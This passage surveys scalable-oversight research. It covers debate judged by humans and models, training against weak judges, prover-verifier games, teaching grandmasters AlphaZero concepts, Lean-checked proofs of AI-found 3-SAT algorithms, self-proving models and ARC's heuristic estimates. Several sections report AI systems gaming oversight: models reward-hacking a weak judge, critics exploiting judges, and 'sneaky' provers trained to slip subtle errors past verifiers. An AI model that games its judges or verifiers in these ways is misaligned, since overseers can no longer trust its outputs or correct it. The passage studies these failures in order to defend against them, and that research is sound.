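Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 per cent (38 of 92 people) to 57.6 per cent (53 of 92). The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was still low, as guessing between two options would give 50 per cent on average. Combining the votes of several people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

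Models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Panels did not reliably correct such errors. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone wrong answers were corrected more often than lone right answers were given up.

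### Training against a weak judge

Debate is mainly meant to provide a training signal. Training demands more of a judge than a single verdict does, because a model rewarded by a weaker judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses mathematics problems with known answers to compare ordinary training on a weak model's verdicts with training in which a critic also argues to that model. Under ordinary training, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate reduced this problem.

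An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but one more round of debate could make up for this. So later rounds may matter in training even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests. The critic can also learn to exploit the judge, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that training may gradually lead to this unless developers constrain both players.

These trials do not use the newer prover–estimator rules, which are meant to prevent obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under those rules and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

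### Solutions that are easier to check

Developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker system can easily check, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this on school mathematics. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

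In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages and methods of training. Each person had 45 seconds per solution, and together they made 15,983 judgements. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on those from the starting model.

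The alternative method trains a large model, the *prover*, against a *verifier* that took about a thousand times less computation to train. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it plays the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over successive rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, but its arithmetic was correct, giving 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father.

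After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved more problems. But its accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60 per cent with the verifier and 80 per cent without it.

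The method worked only when the verifier was neither too weak nor too strong. With a verifier ten times weaker still, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With one as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but people found its solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the solutions, which would seriously limit the method for systems far more capable than people.

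Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier while keeping the answer. In their test with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a single model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues'. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

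The translator has to preserve the solver's answer but not its method, so it can write a new argument for the same answer. This is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, provided a short argument exists, as it always does in school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues also needed known answers for training, and they note that some judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

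### Teaching people the network's concepts

If people could learn a network's shortcut, they could follow its t steps instead of the T steps of the reference procedure. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters some of what AlphaZero had learned.

They began with the network's internal values for each position, a long list of numbers z. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one, and searched for a set of weights v that gives the preferred line at least as high a score at every move:

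v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

The search favoured weights that use only a few of the numbers. Each solution is a candidate concept, and positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of it.

Two filters removed most candidate concepts. The first kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero improved on new examples of it after training on others. The second kept a concept only if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's internal values on its own games than from its internal values on human games, a sign that people might not know the concept yet.

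Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

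The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. But the study had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or after a lesson on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have encouraged the players to look for more surprising moves. They did run such a control with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

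In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. A strong player can work through this explanation, which is much shorter than a full search.

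The study gives some reason to think that experts can learn parts of a shortcut. It doesn't show that they can then check the shortcut, because the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not whether AlphaZero was right. Someone who has learned a concept from a network may notice when the network departs from it, but may also learn any mistake the concept contains. For instance, a Go player who learned from KataGo how to evaluate ring-shaped groups could have picked up its blind spot.

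### Comparing the designs

To test whether a weak checker can handle a learned shortcut, an experiment needs a large difference in steps and an independent way of knowing the right answer. The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Why the checker was weaker | Where the right answer came from | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano | knew little physics | physics, apart from some ambiguous questions | dozens of sub-claims for the judge, a short argument for an expert |
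| Debates about a hidden text | couldn't read the text | the text | none needed |
| Elasky and colleagues | was a less capable model | program tests and puzzle solutions | small |
| Carro and colleagues | didn't know the subject | published facts | none needed |
| Kirchner and colleagues | had 45 seconds, or was a much smaller model | known solutions | small |
| Schut and colleagues | played worse than AlphaZero | AlphaZero's own choice | very large |

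The chess study is the only one that has a reference procedure far too long to write out and the only one that lacks an independent right answer. It is hard to design an experiment with both such a long procedure and independent right answers, because right answers usually come from running the procedure.

On small Hex boards, a perfect program can determine which moves win, but a human judge can't examine every line of play. Two AI systems could debate whether a move chosen by a network that plays without search wins, and researchers could compare the judge's verdict with the perfect program's. The test would be demanding because a single overlooked reply can refute an argument for a forced win, as in chess.

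## Proofs about the algorithm, the answer or the network

Most of the argument in a debate goes unread, but a computer can check every line of a formal proof. The proof may also be far shorter than the computation it is about. For example, if a column of 1,024 plus and minus ones contains p plus ones, one line of algebra proves that it sums to 2p − 1,024, and that line covers all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible columns. For harder problems, people can try to prove that a written algorithm always works, that a single answer is right, or that a particular network is accurate.

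### An algorithm that an AI system found and wrote down

A 3-SAT problem has n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each name up to three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The question is whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. The reference procedure tries all 2ⁿ settings. Under the exponential time hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero.

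An internal Anthropic model found a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026. It wrote 14 million tokens and had no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's model found one the same day. Both algorithms count the settings that meet every condition, and their running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c.

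*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) outlines the method. The method turns the count into a sum over a network of nodes, where every pair of nodes shares a string of bits and each node has a table of numbers. Trying all the strings would take 2ˢ steps, where S is the total number of shared bits. The algorithm instead rewrites the requirement that nodes agree on their shared bits as a sum of positive and negative terms, each quick to calculate. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each extra level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the exponent per shared bit is proportional to 1/√(log K) for K nodes, which produces the square root in the running time.

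This also explains why the algorithm is useless in practice. Ten levels reduce the exponent only 32-fold, but they enlarge the network from 4 nodes to 2²⁰⁴⁸. For problems with as many conditions as switches, Majdoddin calculates that the proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms only when there are at least about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Improvements to the method lower this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so t is smaller than T only for inputs too large for anyone to write down.

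People can trust the algorithms without knowing how the models found them. Both companies wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) explains that this check confirms that the steps lead to the theorem in the file, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. A person still has to read the statement, so Anthropic kept the file containing it short. Szeider read OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

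The papers give running times for an ordinary computer, whereas the Lean proofs use a theoretical machine. Converting a running time from one to the other is routine on paper but laborious in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of combining a few bit strings, which any theorist can see takes polynomial time, but a formal proof of this for a Turing machine is very complicated. According to Novaknown, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, has since supplied machine-checked proofs for most of the missing step, though parts of it remain in prose.

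Because the algorithms are written down, people can also simplify them and work out their consequences. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an elementary 18-page refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but write that the main ideas are their own. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that the new method doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many hardness results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if they rest on a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

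Suppose a company had trained a network to read 3-SAT problems and output the counts, and it was right on every test. The network's weights would be the only exact description of its method. Lean could check a proof about those weights, but someone would first have to find a theorem worth proving. Anthropic's model avoided this problem by writing out an algorithm. The proof is about that algorithm, so it holds whether or not the model's own layers compute anything similar.

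### Answers that come with a proof

A setting of the switches that meets every condition is itself a certificate that such a setting exists. Nobody knows a short certificate for the claim that exactly K settings meet every condition. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, note that short certificates for such claims would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. But a checker can confirm the count through an *interactive proof*, an exchange in which it sends random questions to a more powerful system, the prover.

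The standard conversation for counting is the *sum-check protocol*. Take two switches x and y and the single condition that at least one is on. The expression x + y − xy is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so adding it up over all four settings gives the count, 3. The protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the count is 3. It leaves x open, adds the expression for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, x + 1.
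2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, which gives 6.
3. The prover puts x = 5 into the original expression and sends 5 − 4y. The checker confirms that y = 0 and y = 1 give 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives −23, and so does the original expression, since 5 + 7 − 35 = −23.

A prover that claims 4 has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly differs from the true one at the checker's random value. Here the false line gives 11 instead of 6, and the prover now has to defend 11. Unless a random value happens to fall where the false and true lines meet, the prover's final value is also false, and the checker discovers this by calculating the original expression directly.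 In practice both sides use remainders after division by a large prime. With a prime near a billion, a false count for this example would go undetected at most about twice in a billion attempts.

For 100 switches and 300 conditions, the checker needs on the order of hundreds of arithmetic operations, while the usual prover goes through about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, settings. A faster way of counting does not automatically give a faster proof, because the checker's questions can involve values such as x = 5, which is not a switch setting. To answer them, the prover needs a weighted sum over the remaining settings instead of a count. Goenka and Jhanwar show that the methods behind the new 3-SAT algorithms can also calculate these weighted sums. The prover needs at most n + 3m of them, for n switches and m conditions. When m is proportional to n, this reduces the prover's time to 2^O(n/√log n), apart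 from smaller factors, and leaves the checker's work unchanged. A network that had learned to output counts would not be guaranteed to calculate these sums, so it might give the right count but be unable to answer the checker's questions.

In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training networks to produce the proof together with the answer. They call these *self-proving models*. Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 1,071 and 462 it is 21. The network also has to supply two multipliers, here −3 and 7, which satisfy

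−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21

The checker confirms that this equation holds and that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21.

The researchers trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights on numbers up to 10,000. It gave the right divisor about 99 per cent of the time under every training method, but its ability to prove the answer varied widely:

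| Training | Answers proved to the checker |
|---|---|
| Examples of successful proofs | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the checker | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 96.0% |

In the first row, the network gave the right answer but could not prove it in well over a third of cases. It proved its answers most reliably when it wrote out the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the ordinary reference procedure for this problem, but doing so gives up the saving in written tokens. Euclid's algorithm is short, so writing it out adds few tokens, but writing out a procedure of 10¹² steps would be impossible.

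A self-proving model gives assurance about each answer, which a track record cannot do. The checker rejects every wrong divisor, regardless of which network proposed it or how unusual the two numbers are. If a proof fails, the user knows not to rely on that answer.

This approach requires a checking program that people already trust. In 2025 Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day studied *neural interactive proofs*, in which the checker is also a trained network. One of their test problems was whether two graphs, each a set of points joined by lines, are the same apart from the labels on the points. In a classic interactive proof that they differ, the checker secretly picks one graph and shuffles its labels, and the prover must identify which graph it was. A powerful prover can always do this if the graphs differ but can only guess if they are the same, and it would guess right 20 times in a row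 about once in a million tries.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained networks to ask and answer questions instead of programming this exchange. They also tested language models on whether programs were correct. Their theory connects ideal solutions of the training game with valid proof protocols. Training finds only approximate solutions, so a new prover might still fool a checker that no prover fooled by the end of training, as new adversaries did with KataGo. The method could be useful where nobody can write a checking program, but it replaces the mathematical guarantee with experimental evidence.

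How far certificates can go depends on the question:

| Question | What can convince a checker quickly |
|---|---|
| Is this number composite? | A factor |
| Can all the conditions be met? | A setting that meets them |
| What is the greatest common divisor? | Two multipliers |
| How many settings meet the conditions? | An interactive proof, but no known certificate |
| Which chess move is best? | In general, no known certificate |

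Deciding who wins at chess takes exponential time by any method as the board grows, and most theorists don't expect such problems to have short certificates. If the rules limit the length of games to a fixed power of the board's size, a theorem Adi Shamir proved in 1990 provides an interactive proof of who wins. But the known proofs require the prover to do an enormous calculation related to the full search, which a network that picks moves without searching can't do.

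### Proving that a network is accurate

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how often a whole network is right, rather than proving individual answers correct. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. In the main version, the input is four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the number of runs by 64.

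Understanding how the network works allows a shorter proof. Its single attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number it attends to most. The last number in the input also matters, because the head computes its attention from that position. Once the largest and last numbers are fixed, the proof can find the most harmful value the other numbers could take. If the network answers correctly when they all take that value, it also answers correctly for any other values they could take. The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of three values, of which there are 64³, or about 262,000.

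Still shorter proofs replace the network's large tables of numbers with simple approximations, such as "attention rises steadily with size", and bound the error. They run faster but guarantee less. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave better guarantees.

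The guarantees weaken because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each able to shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But without information about their directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to reverse the answer. In a deeper network, the error allowed for at each layer carries into the next. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors without known structure as a key obstacle for larger models.

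Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross applied the method to networks that combine two shuffles of five objects. Testing all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs is easy, so they aimed instead to measure how good an explanation was. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than testing every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee, although they had seemed to account for much of what the networks did.

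Both tasks have exact definitions of a right answer. A proof that a network correctly judges whether a medical study has a clear flaw would first need a formal definition of "clear flaw". If that definition is a model of human judgement, the proof shows only that the network agrees with that model.

### Estimates that allow for errors to cancel

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, is looking for a weaker alternative to proof that is still based on a network's structure. A *heuristic estimate* treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related, and is then revised.

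Suppose a unit in a network adds up 100 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, multiplies the sum by 0.1 and replaces negative results with zero. The scaled sum has an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1. If the inputs are independent, it closely follows a bell curve, so the unit's average output should be 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The exact answer is 0.398. Sampling would need roughly 340,000 random sets of inputs to get equally close, while a proof that allowed for the worst case would have to consider that all 100 inputs might be +1 together.

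If a second unit is added and the two are unrelated, the average product of their outputs is about 0.399², or 0.16. If the second unit has exactly the same weights as the first, the average is 0.5. An estimator that detects the identical weights can correct its estimate. In a trained network, the hard part is finding the relationships that matter, because training creates a great many of them.

This approach could be most valuable for behaviour too rare to appear in samples. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion inputs, a million tests will probably miss it, but an estimate from the weights might not. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often small language models produce a given rare token. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal values gave better estimates than plain sampling, but sampling that deliberately searched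 for likely triggers gave the best estimates.

### Whether there is always a reason

Some computations may have no explanation much shorter than running them on every input. If a network has learned one of these, neither a compact proof nor a heuristic estimate would help. ARC responds that behaviour that looks like an outrageous coincidence should have a reason, and that an explanation only has to cover such behaviour.

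Eric Neyman of ARC turned this idea into a precise claim in 2025, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*. It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs share an output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if their outputs behaved randomly, about one in 2ⁿ of those outputs would also end in n zeros. For n = 10, that is about 1,024 out of a million, and the chance of finding none would be around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with none needs an explanation.

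The conjecture holds that there is an efficient checker that accepts any circuit with this strange feature if given the right short piece of advice for that circuit, but rejects at least 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice only has to point to structure that random circuits almost never have. It need not be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept a few circuits.

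The conjecture does not require the advice to be easy to find. Someone could build a circuit with the strange feature and scramble it so that its design is hard to recover. The design might serve as advice, but an auditor without it could be in the same position as the critic in the factoring debate, who knows that a factor exists but can't name it. ARC hopes that training makes the advice easier to find for neural networks. Training finds the weights through many small changes that each reduce the error, so it might be possible to build an explanation alongside them with a similar amount of computation. The explanation could then be about as long as the list of weights. A person need not be able to read it, as long as an estimator can use it.

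Later in 2025, ARC adopted a more measurable goal. Given suitable advice about a network's structure, an estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is a modest standard for ordinary averages, which sampling already measures well, but it is valuable because the same estimator might also work for rare events.

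Even very small trained networks are hard to explain. In January 2026 Hilton released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks on short lists of numbers. The largest one that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into another with 432 weights, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but had not fully explained it. A short explanation may still exist, but having all the weights, a simple task and a precise definition of the right answer has not yet been enough to find one.
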